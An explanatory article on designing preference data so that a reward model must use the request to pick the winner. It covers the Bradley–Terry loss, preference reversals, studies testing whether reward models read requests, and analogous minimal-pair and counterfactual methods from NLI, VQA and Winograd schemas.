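# Designing preference collection so that the winning response depends on the request

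## When does only the request decide which response is better?

Preference data records people's choices between responses written by language models. Developers rely on it for tasks such as writing a story or giving advice, where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Each comparison consists of a request, two responses to it, and a label marking the better response. The request includes everything the user sends, any earlier conversation, and any standing instructions from the operator. Researchers usually call it the prompt or the instruction. Developers use thousands of comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a request and a response and returns a single number, the score. They then train the language model to produce responses with higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

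A reward model should score a response as an answer to a particular request, but many comparisons do not require this. If one response is garbled and the other is fluent, a model can predict the label from the two responses alone. What a reward model learns about requests therefore depends a good deal on the comparisons it is trained on.

### From comparisons to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an early large preference collection, which OpenAI used to train its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each request. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so nine responses yield 36. The reward model's training set contained about 33,000 requests.

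Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a graded scale, running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", as the most common format today. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used one for NVIDIA's public set of 40,476 comparisons. Three to five of the more than 6,400 annotators independently judged each pair. The team kept the three judgments that agreed most, discarded the pair if those differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them. Language models now do some of the labelling too. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) pipeline, people label a "gold" set under a strict protocol, and language models guided by those judgments produce the "silver" labels used to train the reward model.

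A label records only that one response was better than the other, no matter who supplies it. Lambert notes that both responses may be wrong.

The usual route from labels to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule for paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to request x. The rule sets the probability that y₁ beats y₂ at

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

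Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give one half, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all comparisons, the loss

−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) = log(1 + e^(−gap)),

where the gap is the winner's score minus the loser's and the logarithm is the natural one. A model with no opinion has a gap of 0 and a loss of log 2, about 0.69. If it favours the right response by 2, the loss is 0.13; if it favours the wrong one by 2, the loss is 2.13.

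Only the difference of two scores enters this formula, and both scores belong to the same request. Suppose someone adds to every score a term c(x) that depends on the request alone. Then

[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂),

and every probability and every loss stays as it was. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, states this as a proposition and concludes that the zero point of the scores is arbitrary for each request. A reward model that has learned to tell hard requests from easy ones, or dangerous requests from harmless ones, gains nothing on the loss from that knowledge unless it also changes how two responses compare.

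The same cancellation happens when developers use the scores. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses to requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the standard objective as the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the language model as it was before this stage. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The same paper states in a lemma that two reward functions differing only by a function of the request lead to the same optimal language model.

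Best-of-N selection is simpler and leaves the language model unchanged. It draws N responses to a request and returns the one with the highest score. For example, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) drew 16 candidates per request in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*. Adding the same constant to all 16 scores does not change which candidate scores highest.

A term that depends on the response alone does not cancel. It helps to split the score into three parts:

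r(x, y) = c(x) + g(y) + h(x, y).

The first part cancels out. The second, g, scores the response the same way whatever the user asked. Only the third, h, can measure how well a response fits its request. A model in which h is zero can still reach a low loss if g separates winners from losers in the training data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that some existing reward models come close to this condition. In best-of-N selection, a model in which h is zero would rank a given list of candidates in the same order for every request.

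### Two comparisons

Suppose the request is "How do I boil an egg so that the yolk stays soft?" One response gives a time and a method. The other repeats its own first line, gives the boiling point of water as 50 °C and breaks off mid-sentence. The second response is worse, and it would be worse for nearly any other request too. If the request were for a packing list, both responses would be useless, but the garbled one would still lose, so g decides the label here rather than the request.

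Suppose two responses explain recursion, the programming technique, and both are correct and well written. The first is a one-sentence definition saying that a function solves a problem by calling itself on a smaller version of that problem. The second is a long tutorial with worked programs. The definition wins if the user asked "What is recursion? One sentence, please", and the tutorial wins if the user asked "Teach me recursion from the beginning, with code I can run". Someone who sees only the two responses may prefer long or short answers, but has no basis for judging which response is better.

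Ordinary annotation mixes the two cases. The HelpSteer3 guidelines that Wang and colleagues gave their annotators include checkboxes for repetitions and awkward phrasing, which annotators can spot from the response alone. Other boxes, for a missed requirement or an answer in the wrong language, can be judged only against the request. Even judgments of length depend partly on the request. Under the guidelines, one of two equally long responses may count as verbose and the other as succinct, depending on what the user asked for. The final preference label combines all of these judgments into one number, and a reward model trained on that number cannot learn from it which consideration decided the preference.

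How the losing responses are produced also matters. Zhao warns that if all of them are obviously bad, a model trained on the data may learn only coarse distinctions, such as preferences about format. But if the responses in a pair are too similar, the labels become noisy and expensive.

A comparison is request-dependent if its winner cannot be predicted better than chance from the responses alone. A comparison can fail this condition even when the request gives a decisive reason for the label. In Lambert's example, a model writes a short poem about a goldfish twice, once under the rule that every sentence must start with the letter g and once without it, and the two poems are compared under the request that contains the rule. Lambert remarks that the poem written without the rule was also the weaker poem, so a judge who never saw the rule could have picked the winner on quality. The judge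 could also have guessed the rule after noticing that every sentence in the other poem starts with g.

A comparison can also fall short in the opposite way, when neither the responses nor the request determines which response is better. Amartya Sen called a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" otherwise. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, apply this distinction to preference labels and suggest that many, perhaps most, comparisons call for a non-basic judgment. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor. The request can then decide the winner only if it includes that fact. If the fact is missing, each annotator has to guess, and the label reflects that guess.

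### What a preference reversal does to the loss

In a preference reversal, the same two responses are compared under two different requests, and a different response wins each time. This guarantees that the winner depends on the request for that pair of responses, as in the recursion example. The term comes from Pitis and colleagues, who change which response wins by changing the context attached to a request. Here, that context counts as part of the request.

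Consider a response-only scorer, meaning a model or a person that judges the two responses without seeing the request. Call the responses A and B, and let the scorer put A above B by a gap d, which may be negative. Because the scorer does not see the request, d is the same in both comparisons. Under the first request A wins, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−d)). Under the second B wins, so the gap counts the other way and the loss is log(1 + e^d). Adding the two gives

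log[(1 + e^(−d))(1 + e^d)] = log(2 + e^d + e^(−d)).

The product of e^d and e^(−d) is always 1, so their sum is at least 2, with equality only when both are 1. The total loss is therefore smallest at d = 0, where it equals log 4, or 2 log 2, about 1.39. A model that assigns even odds to both comparisons has this loss. Scoring either response above the other increases it.

When d = 2, the scorer strongly favours A. Its loss is 0.13 where A wins and 2.13 where B wins, about 2.25 in total. A model that uses the request can instead score the right response 2 higher each time, so its loss is 0.13 in both cases.

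| Size of the gap | Response-only scorer, total loss | Scorer that reverses its gap correctly, total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 1.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4.04 | 0.04 |

When d is not 0, the response-only scorer picks the same response both times, so it is right once and wrong once, and its accuracy is exactly 50%. Using a larger model or one that judges prose better doesn't change this. When d = 0, the scorer picks neither response, and a coin toss would also average 50%.

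In an ordinary comparison, such as one between a sound response and a garbled one, a larger response-only gap d always lowers the loss, so training keeps widening it. In a reversal, the slope of the total loss with respect to d is σ(d) − σ(−d). This has the same sign as d, so training on the pair pushes the gap back toward zero. The total loss can fall below 1.39 only through h, the part of the score that depends on request and response together.

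This result holds only if each response wins equally often. If the tutorial is the better response for three requests in a data set for every one where the definition is better, a response-only scorer that always ranks the tutorial higher is right 75% of the time. The lowest loss it can reach is about 0.56 per comparison, compared with 0.69 in the balanced case.

Noisy labels weaken the incentive but don't remove it. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. People also sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 judgments after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

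If the labels on a reversal are equally likely to be right under both requests, labeling errors don't change the response-only scorer's expected loss, and its minimum is still 1.39. But a model that uses the request perfectly can no longer get near zero. If contractors err independently and equally often, 73% agreement means that labels are right about 84% of the time, and the lowest possible expected loss on a reversal is about 0.89. The gain from using the request shrinks from 1.39 to about 0.5. Reversals with a clear winner under each request should therefore be considerably more useful than reversals between near-ties.

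The derivation rules out scorers that ignore the request, but it doesn't show that the remaining ones understand it. A reward model can get below 1.39 with a shallow match between request and response, such as the number of words they share. In their work on small reward models, Wang and colleagues have a model guess the request from the response, then score the guess by its word overlap with the real request, with 1 as a perfect score. If that measure were applied directly to responses, a response that merely copied the request would score 1.

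An equally crude rule gets both comparisons in the recursion pair right by preferring the longer response if the request contains the word "teach" and the shorter one otherwise. This rule uses the request but considers only the length of the responses, so it would make the same choices if the tutorial were about an unrelated topic.

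## Do reward models read the request?

A reward model can fit ordinary comparisons largely without h, the part of the score that depends on the request and response together. *RRM* (2024), an early paper on the problem, described standard reward training as unable to distinguish contextual signals from "context-free artifacts". Researchers have since tested trained models for this problem by keeping the responses fixed and changing the request. Some replaced the request with an unrelated one or deleted it. Others wrote new requests under which a different response should win, and those tests are the easiest to interpret.

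### Swapping in an unrelated request

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model with about eight billion parameters, on two of its training data sets. For each comparison they computed the gap between the winning and losing responses' scores, first with the original request and then with other requests drawn at random from the same data set. The gaps stayed centred near their original values. The result is presented as a plot of means and standard deviations, which doesn't give an error rate.

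Their explanation is that possible responses vastly outnumber the examples in any data set, so almost every pair of responses appears in only one comparison. Training can then widen the score gap in each pair separately, because the same pair almost never appears again with a request that reverses the preference.

It is less clear that the stable gaps are mistakes. Suppose a request for a packing list is paired with two explanations of recursion, one correct and one muddled. One could argue that the gap should be zero because both responses are useless, or that the reward model should keep much of its gap because the correct explanation is still a better piece of writing. An ordinary preference label settles only the matched case, and annotators might well disagree about the mismatched one.

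The test does show something about where the winner's lead came from. Under a request x, the gap between two responses is

[g(y₁) − g(y₂)] + [h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₂)].

A random request usually has little to do with either response, so the second bracket should be small, or should average out over many such requests. That leaves roughly the difference in g. If the gap under the original request is about the same size, that request contributed little to it.

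Two explanations fit that finding. The model may be poor at using requests, or most of the comparisons may resemble the boiled-egg example, where the winner would beat the loser under nearly any request. In the second case, the model was right to rely on g. Replacing requests at random can't show which explanation is correct. If the model still prefers the same response when a new request clearly calls for the other one, that is stronger evidence that it uses requests poorly.

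Mao and colleagues tested QRM on comparisons from its own training data, so it may have memorised which response won.

### What reward models memorise

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured this kind of memorisation. They trained the same small reward model, built on Llama-3.2-1B, on 25 overlapping subsets of a preference data set. For each comparison, they averaged the probability that the model gave to the correct winner over the 20 runs that included the comparison, and subtracted the average over the five that did not. A large difference means the model gets the comparison right only after training on it.

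They did this for two collections of conversations, PRISM and Community. PRISM has about 57,900 comparisons from 1,400 people, with responses from 21 language models. The part of Community they used has about 137,000 comparisons from 770 people, and the responses in each comparison come from a single model. A scaled-down run with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions.

To find out what the reward models had learned, Verhoeven and colleagues described every response by 84 features, such as its length, its politeness and whether it complied with the user, and added metadata about the users and the models that wrote the responses. They then trained a small network to predict, from the differences between winner and loser, how well the reward model would do on each comparison. On comparisons left out of training, these features accounted for 52% of the variation in the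 reward model's performance in PRISM and 38% in Community.

In PRISM, one of the strongest predictors was which model had written each response. The reward models had evidently learned the styles of well-liked models and favoured them. They also favoured longer and more complex responses, even where these were inappropriate. In many of the comparisons they had to memorise, the winning response was brief, sometimes a single word. Many one-word answers probably won because the request called for one. If so, the reward models were memorising some of the cases from which they could have learned to use the request.

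This evidence is indirect, because Verhoeven and colleagues never removed or changed a request. Their features also include whether a response complies, which depends on what the user asked as well as on the response. They caution that their results are associations and don't establish what the reward models compute internally.

### Deleting the request

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied reward models for mathematical reasoning. Unlike the models discussed so far, these estimate the probability that a solution is correct and are trained on right-or-wrong labels instead of comparisons. The team sampled 32 solutions to each question, altered the input, and recorded how much each score changed.

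Deleting the question changed the scores less than deleting half of the solution's steps, and removing everything except the final answer changed them most. Pairing a solution with the wrong question had a moderate effect. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones had a larger effect, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

Changes in the raw score are hard to interpret because they may include c(x), the part that depends only on the request and doesn't affect how responses are ranked. Best-of-N selection avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues had a reward model pick one of several solutions and measured how often the pick was correct. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over four sets of mathematics problems.

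| Model writing the solutions | Reward model | No selection | Question kept | Question deleted | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, 16 solutions | Skywork-o1, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, 8 solutions | Llama-3.1 8B, trained on outcomes | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, 8 solutions | Llama-3.1 8B, trained on steps | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

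The Llama rows are more informative because the Qwen model was already so accurate that selection added only about two points. With the question deleted, the two Llama reward models still produced roughly 70% and 77% of the improvement they had produced with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that the importance of understanding the problem has been overstated.

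The last column complicates that conclusion. Shuffling the questions would not change the accuracy of a response-only scorer, but it erased all of the Llama reward models' improvement. These models do use the question when it is present, even though they can do fairly well without it.

The likely reason is that a solution to a word problem still contains much of the question's information after the question is deleted. The solution repeats the quantities and the people's names, and ends with what was found. The method that Wang and colleagues proposed for small reward models, in which a model guesses the request from the response, depends on the response containing this information.

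Shuffling the questions has the same problem as random replacement. No candidate answers the question it is paired with, so there is no correct ranking to recover. Changing only the numbers is a better design because it usually makes a correct solution incorrect, so the score should drop. But Xu and colleagues measured only the size of the change, not its direction, so their result shows that the models are sensitive to the numbers but not that they respond correctly.

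Deleting context from a judge's input does more harm when the response doesn't show what it was supposed to follow. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested language models as judges that look for errors. In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system answered that its retrieved passages did not include the cost. Given only this answer, a judge found nothing wrong in three runs. When it was also given the passages, one of which included a price range, it flagged the answer.

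The same thing happened across whole data sets. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims with their source documents, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, on a measure where 0.5 is chance. Access to the source mattered more than the choice of judge, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17.

Kumar and colleagues also had a language model revise its answers to instruction-following tasks using a judge's feedback. Feedback from a judge that had not seen the task lowered the share of constraints the answers met from 84% to 70%, while telling the model to revise without any feedback raised it to 87%. Feedback from a judge that saw the user's message but not the constraints lowered the share nearly as much. Operators often put such constraints in standing instructions, so a judge that sees only the user's message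 can miss the part of the request that matters.

In an experiment that varied four inputs separately, showing the user's question neither increased the number of errors found nor reduced false alarms. The source accounted for the whole gain in errors found, and stating the requirements reduced false alarms the most. These results are about finding errors in single answers, not choosing between two responses, but they suggest that deleting a request is an informative test only if the response doesn't already contain what the judge needs.

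### Could a model do without requests from the start?

A more direct measure than deleting the request from a finished model's input is to train a reward model only on pairs of responses, without the requests, and count how often it picks the winner in new comparisons. Accuracy near 50% would suggest that the data set is largely request-dependent, while 80% would mean that a model can pick most winners from the responses alone. A high score for this model, which language researchers call a partial-input baseline, doesn't prove that a model trained with the requests ignores them. Two related experiments are relevant to the question but don't measure it.

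In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on full requests but only the opening portion of each response. They tested the models on RewardBench, a standard collection of comparisons for evaluating reward models. With a training set of 80,000 Skywork comparisons, accuracy was 75.85% using full responses, 76.35% using the first 40% of each response, and still 69.92% using the first quarter. On another data set, cutting the responses in half raised accuracy from 65.96% to 72.16%.

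So the opening of a response is often enough to predict the label. It might show how well the response fits the request, or it might show a fault that has nothing to do with the request. Qi and colleagues give an example of the second kind, in which the user asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger and one response begins by stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. That statement is false whatever the user asked, so anyone who can compare decimals can pick the losing response without seeing the request.

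*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) trains a decoder to recover the request from a response. The evaluation covered helpfulness, mathematics and safety. The decoder was up to 87.7% accurate at telling a winning response from a perturbed rewrite of it, but its accuracy at telling the winning response from the losing one in a preference pair stayed near 50% however much data it was trained on.

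In those pairs, both responses indicate their request about equally well, so the label depends on something else. That could be general quality, which a response-only scorer can judge, or a particular requirement that only one response met. For example, both responses can be recognisable as answers to a request for a goldfish poem when only one obeys the rule about the letter g. The decoder's result rules out one easy way of using the request, which is to check whether a response is on topic.

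### Requests written to change the winner

There is no uncertainty about what the gap should be if every response is a reasonable answer to every request and only the best choice changes. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark built this way. It has 1,097 instances: 397 from general chat, 253 from writing, 225 from reasoning and 222 from safety. Each instance contains four responses to the same basic task and four requests, each written to make a different response the right choice.

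They started with 5,551 requests from existing test sets and removed duplicates, non-English text, and requests that told the model to play a role, which left 3,371. For each request, they chose four style profiles. A profile sets five properties, each on a five-step scale: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and how tightly the text is organised. Any two profiles for the same request had to differ by at least eight steps in total. Seven language models each wrote a share of the responses.

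After the four responses were written, a language model received them together and wrote a request for each. Each request describes a situation or need that would make its response the most suitable, without naming the style. In an instance about armed robbery, one response is a short, formal definition, and its request comes from someone preparing legal documents who needs precise, standard terminology. Another response is long and chatty, and its request asks for an explanation that will hold the attention of teenagers at a community safety workshop. Zhou and Li then added two paraphrases of every request, making 12 requests per instance and 13,164 overall.

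Two language models reviewed the responses and the requests, and a third settled their disagreements. Among other things, the reviewers scored how strongly each request favoured its intended winner. Programs checked the answers to mathematics and coding tasks, so that a wrong answer would not reveal which response was meant to lose. People inspected a random 20% of the instances.

Any two of the four responses, with the requests written for them, form a preference reversal. Each instance contains six reversals, and the benchmark contains 6,582, each in three phrasings. A scorer that is given only the responses therefore gets exactly half of the pairwise choices right and picks the best of the four exactly 25% of the time.

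Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and judging set-ups. The table compares some of them with a response-only scorer. The last column gives the share of cases where all three phrasings of a request led to the same ranking of the four responses.

| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Same ranking in three phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response-only scorer | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
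| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, judging each response good or not | 66.81% | 43.82% | 34.58% |

The best models clearly use the request, but they are far from reliable. Suppose that a model gets both halves of a reversal right in a share b of cases and both halves wrong in a share w. In the remaining cases it keeps the same favourite and is right once. Its pairwise accuracy is then

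b + (1 − b − w)/2 = (1 + b − w)/2.

An accuracy of 69.97% means that b exceeds w by about 40 percentage points, so the leading model handled between 40% and 70% of the reversals correctly. In at least 30% of them, it either preferred the same response under both requests or preferred the wrong response under each. In the second kind of error, the model's preference changes with the request, but in the wrong direction.

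RM-Mistral-7B, the lowest-scoring trained reward model, scored 50.01% on pairs and 25.15% on the best of four, almost exactly what a scorer would get without seeing the request. Some other models scored below 50%. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 30% when it rated each response from 1 to 10. The benchmark counts ties as failures and whole-number ratings often tie, so its low score probably reflects the rating scale more than a preference for the wrong response.

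Size alone did little to close the gap. The largest judges in the test, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, did about as well as a dedicated reward model with eight billion parameters. Both judges date from 2025 and are well behind the strongest now available, which may score higher.

Some of their low consistency may come from the order of the responses rather than the wording of the request, because Zhou and Li shuffled the responses before asking a judge to rank them. High consistency is also not good in itself, since a model with no access to the request would be perfectly consistent.

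The main doubt about the benchmark is whether its labels are right, since language models wrote the requests and responses and did most of the checking. When a reward model scores another response above the intended winner, the request may not have favoured the winner strongly enough. The four responses in an instance also differ mainly in style, so the benchmark tests whether a reward model can match tone or level of detail to a reader, not whether it can detect a missed constraint. Zhou and Li did not examine whether training with a reward model that scores higher on the benchmark produces a better language model.

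*PairPref* (2026) uses a similar design to test assistants. It holds a request and the user's lasting preference fixed across two situations, one in which the preference should guide the answer and one in which the assistant should set it aside. Both situations offer the same four replies. One follows the preference, one departs from it while acknowledging it, one departs from it without acknowledging it, and one answers an unrelated task. The unrelated reply identifies assistants that avoid the preference without doing what the user asked. The objection to random replacement doesn't apply here either, since each situation has a suitable reply among the four. The design would work equally well for reward models.

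Length can also mislead a model trained on reversals, as Mao and colleagues found in an experiment with SHP, a public preference data set. They added copies of comparisons with the winner and loser swapped, and appended a sentence to each copy's request to make the new label reasonable. If the original winner was the longer response, the sentence asked for a response as short as possible; otherwise it asked for one as long as possible. A small reward model averaged 46.4% on RewardBench when trained on this mixture, against 52.0% when trained only on the original comparisons. The part of the mixture-trained model's reward that did not depend on the request favoured the responses that people had originally rejected. Mao and colleagues attribute this to length, which was much easier to learn than whatever had made the original winners better.

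## How did language researchers build examples that cannot be solved from one part?

Keeping the responses and changing the request is a new use of an older method. During the 2010s, researchers building language-understanding datasets found that a classifier could often get the answer from one part of an example alone, so they wrote examples in which that part fits more than one answer.

The best-known case is natural language inference (NLI), in which a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). SNLI, a data set from Stanford, contains more than half a million such pairs. To build it, researchers showed crowd workers photo captions as premises and asked them to write three new sentences for each caption, one per label. One caption reads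 "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The worker wrote that there are at least three people on the dock (entailment), that the woman is selling the sticks to help provide for her family (neutral), and that she is not taking money for any of them (contradiction).

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later collection drawn from more kinds of text, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for the same baseline. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69.0% on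 SNLI with a neural network that also received only the hypothesis.

The clues came from the habits of the workers who wrote the sentences. To write a sentence that must be true, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some". For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or a cause. For a contradiction, they used a negation or described someone as asleep, which conflicts with almost anything a person in a photo might be doing. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 hypotheses containing "Nobody", all of them contradictions. Length was also a clue, because about half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral and about half of those with five or fewer were entailed. Gururangan and colleagues trace some of these habits to the instructions. The one worked example that workers saw changed two dogs in a field to "animals outdoors" for entailment and added "to catch a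 stick" for neutral.

A hypothesis-only classifier ignores the premise, just as a response-only scorer ignores the request. A closer parallel is the Story Cloze task, where a model reads a four-sentence story and picks the better of two endings. Poliak and colleagues report that an earlier team got the best result on that task by ignoring the story and comparing the writing style of the endings.

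The analogy between NLI and preference data is limited because a preference label depends partly on the general quality of the response. A scorer can correctly reject a garbled response without seeing the request. An NLI label, however, describes a relation between two sentences, so a classifier shouldn't be able to predict it from one of them. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) calls such a prediction "ill-defined".

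Even in NLI, some clues are not accidents of data collection. Poliak and colleagues tested ten data sets, and their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six. In one of these, many of the hypotheses that didn't follow from their premises were ungrammatical, and the model seems to have used that, much as a response-only scorer would use broken prose. In another, it learned that experts are sentient and campaigns are not, which is true regardless of the premise but makes the example a poor test of inference.

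Gururangan and colleagues found two problems with deleting the easy examples. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a clue to those labels. Deletion also discards true information, such as that a dog is an animal. The individual examples are correct, but the clues appear more often with some labels than others. The researchers suggest balancing the clues across labels, which the constructions below do one example at a time.

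### Two photographs for one question

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a photograph, but it could often guess the answer from the question alone. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) examined this problem in a widely used data set called VQA. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. People had written the questions while looking at the photographs, so they tended to ask about a clock tower only when there was one.

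For each question, Goyal and colleagues looked for a second photograph that would change the answer. They used an image-recognition network to find the 24 photographs most similar to the original. A crowd worker saw these with the question and the original answer, and picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. If the question was "What is the woman doing?" and the answer was "Playing tennis", the new photograph had to show a woman doing something else. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph, and their most common answer became its label.

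The question had to make sense for the photograph, so photographs with no woman in them did not qualify. A pair that included one would have had the same defect as a randomly swapped request.

Workers could also say that none of the 24 photographs was suitable, and they did so for 22% of the questions. Sometimes the object was too small for similar photographs to include it. In other cases a suitable photograph would be rare, as when the worker needed a banana that wasn't yellow. In about 9% of questions, the ten new answers agreed with the original one, so the new photograph had not changed the answer as intended. Goyal and colleagues caught these failures because they collected the answers in a separate round. If they had trusted the person who picked the photograph, those pairs would have entered the dataset with wrong labels.

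They also explain why making every answer equally common across the whole data set would not be enough. Questions starting "Is there a clock" had the answer "yes" 98% of the time, while those starting "Is the man standing" had the answer "no" 69% of the time. Such patterns can cancel out in the totals and still let a model guess each answer from the question's opening words. Similarly, in preference data where long and short responses win equally often overall, a model may still learn that long tutorials win and long apologies lose. A preference reversal prevents this for its own pair of responses.

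A model that received only the question scored 48.2% on the original test data and 41.4% on the balanced version. Even after balancing, a question-only model got 67% of yes/no questions right, well above the 50% that perfect pairing would allow. The questions without a second photograph and the failed changes probably account for much of the difference. The pairs also let researchers measure how often a full model trained on the original data changed its answer with the photograph. One such model gave the same answer to both photographs in 59.9% of pairs and was right about both in only 13.5%.

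### Minimal pairs

Linguists have long used minimal pairs to isolate one feature of a language. For example, two words that differ in a single sound and mean different things show that the language treats the sounds as distinct. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, applied the idea to pronouns. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words, and the difference changes who or what a pronoun refers to. The name comes from an example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which city councilmen refuse a group of demonstrators a permit. One version ends "because they feared violence" and the other "because they advocated violence". "They" means the councilmen in the first version and the demonstrators in the second. In the test, a program sees one version, chosen at random, and must say who "they" are. A program that always picks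 the nearest noun, or the first one, has exactly a 50% chance of being right. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that any clue outside the changed word points to the same answer in both sentences, so it is wrong in one of them. The argument about response-only scorers and preference reversals has the same form.

The changed word can itself be a clue, and two further rules deal with this. One excludes the pair "The women stopped taking the pills because they were [pregnant/carcinogenic]", because pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic, so a program could match each adjective to its noun and ignore the rest of the sentence. The other excludes a pair in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast or so slow, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in ordinary text. A request for "a tutorial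 with code" has the same flaw if only one of the two responses contains the word "tutorial".

Experts wrote the schemas, and Davis alone wrote most of the published collection. He and his colleagues also judged whether each schema met the rules, with no separate panel. That proved harder than they expected. A schema should read so naturally that nobody notices the ambiguity, but Kocijan and colleagues know of no one who has tested this. Small additions can also spoil a schema. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small," readers take "it" to mean the suitcase. If the sentence first mentions that the trophy is an awkward shape, they take "it" to mean the trophy, and the sentence stops making sense.

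In a 2016 contest, no program did much better than chance. By November 2019, a language model trained on similar problems had passed 90%. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that a program can solve Winograd schemas without having common sense in general. The pairing made clues outside the changed word useless, as intended, but it could not guarantee that a correct answer came from the kind of reasoning the designers had in mind.

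Programs can produce minimal pairs in bulk if the contrast is simple enough. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and each set tests one point of English grammar. One pair is "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". Linguists wrote a template for each set, and a program filled it from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. The templates kept the two sentences equal in length and let them differ in at most one vocabulary item. A language model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

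To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people choose the acceptable sentence in five pairs from every set. The majority choice matched the template's label 96.4% of the time, and individual choices matched it 88.6% of the time. The team dropped two other sets that failed the check.

Templates limit variety. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP for sentences with little structural diversity and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that some sentences are odd, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argue that both sentences in such a pair are equally implausible, so the grammar still accounts for the difference. This argument works for a test of grammar, but it would be weaker for training data because a model might learn the template.

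BLiMP also shows that a minimal pair doesn't have to depend on context. "The cats annoys Tim" is the worse sentence whatever came before it. In reward-score terms, g alone determines the better sentence in every BLiMP pair. The controls for length and vocabulary remove shortcuts within the pair, but they don't make the answer depend on anything outside it.

### Editing until the label changes

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to edit existing examples instead of labelling new ones. For film reviews, each worker received a review labelled positive or negative and had to revise it so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed a reviewer's description of the film *Election* from "highly fascinating and thoroughly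 captivating" to "highly expected and thoroughly mind numbing".

The last instruction separates what causes the label from what merely accompanies it. A word like "horror" may appear more often in negative reviews, but a worker turning a negative review into a positive one has no reason to change it. The word then appears in both the original and the revised review, so it predicts neither label. The instruction still allows different edits. Two workers revised each review, and the places they changed overlapped by only about a quarter on average, with less overlap in longer reviews.

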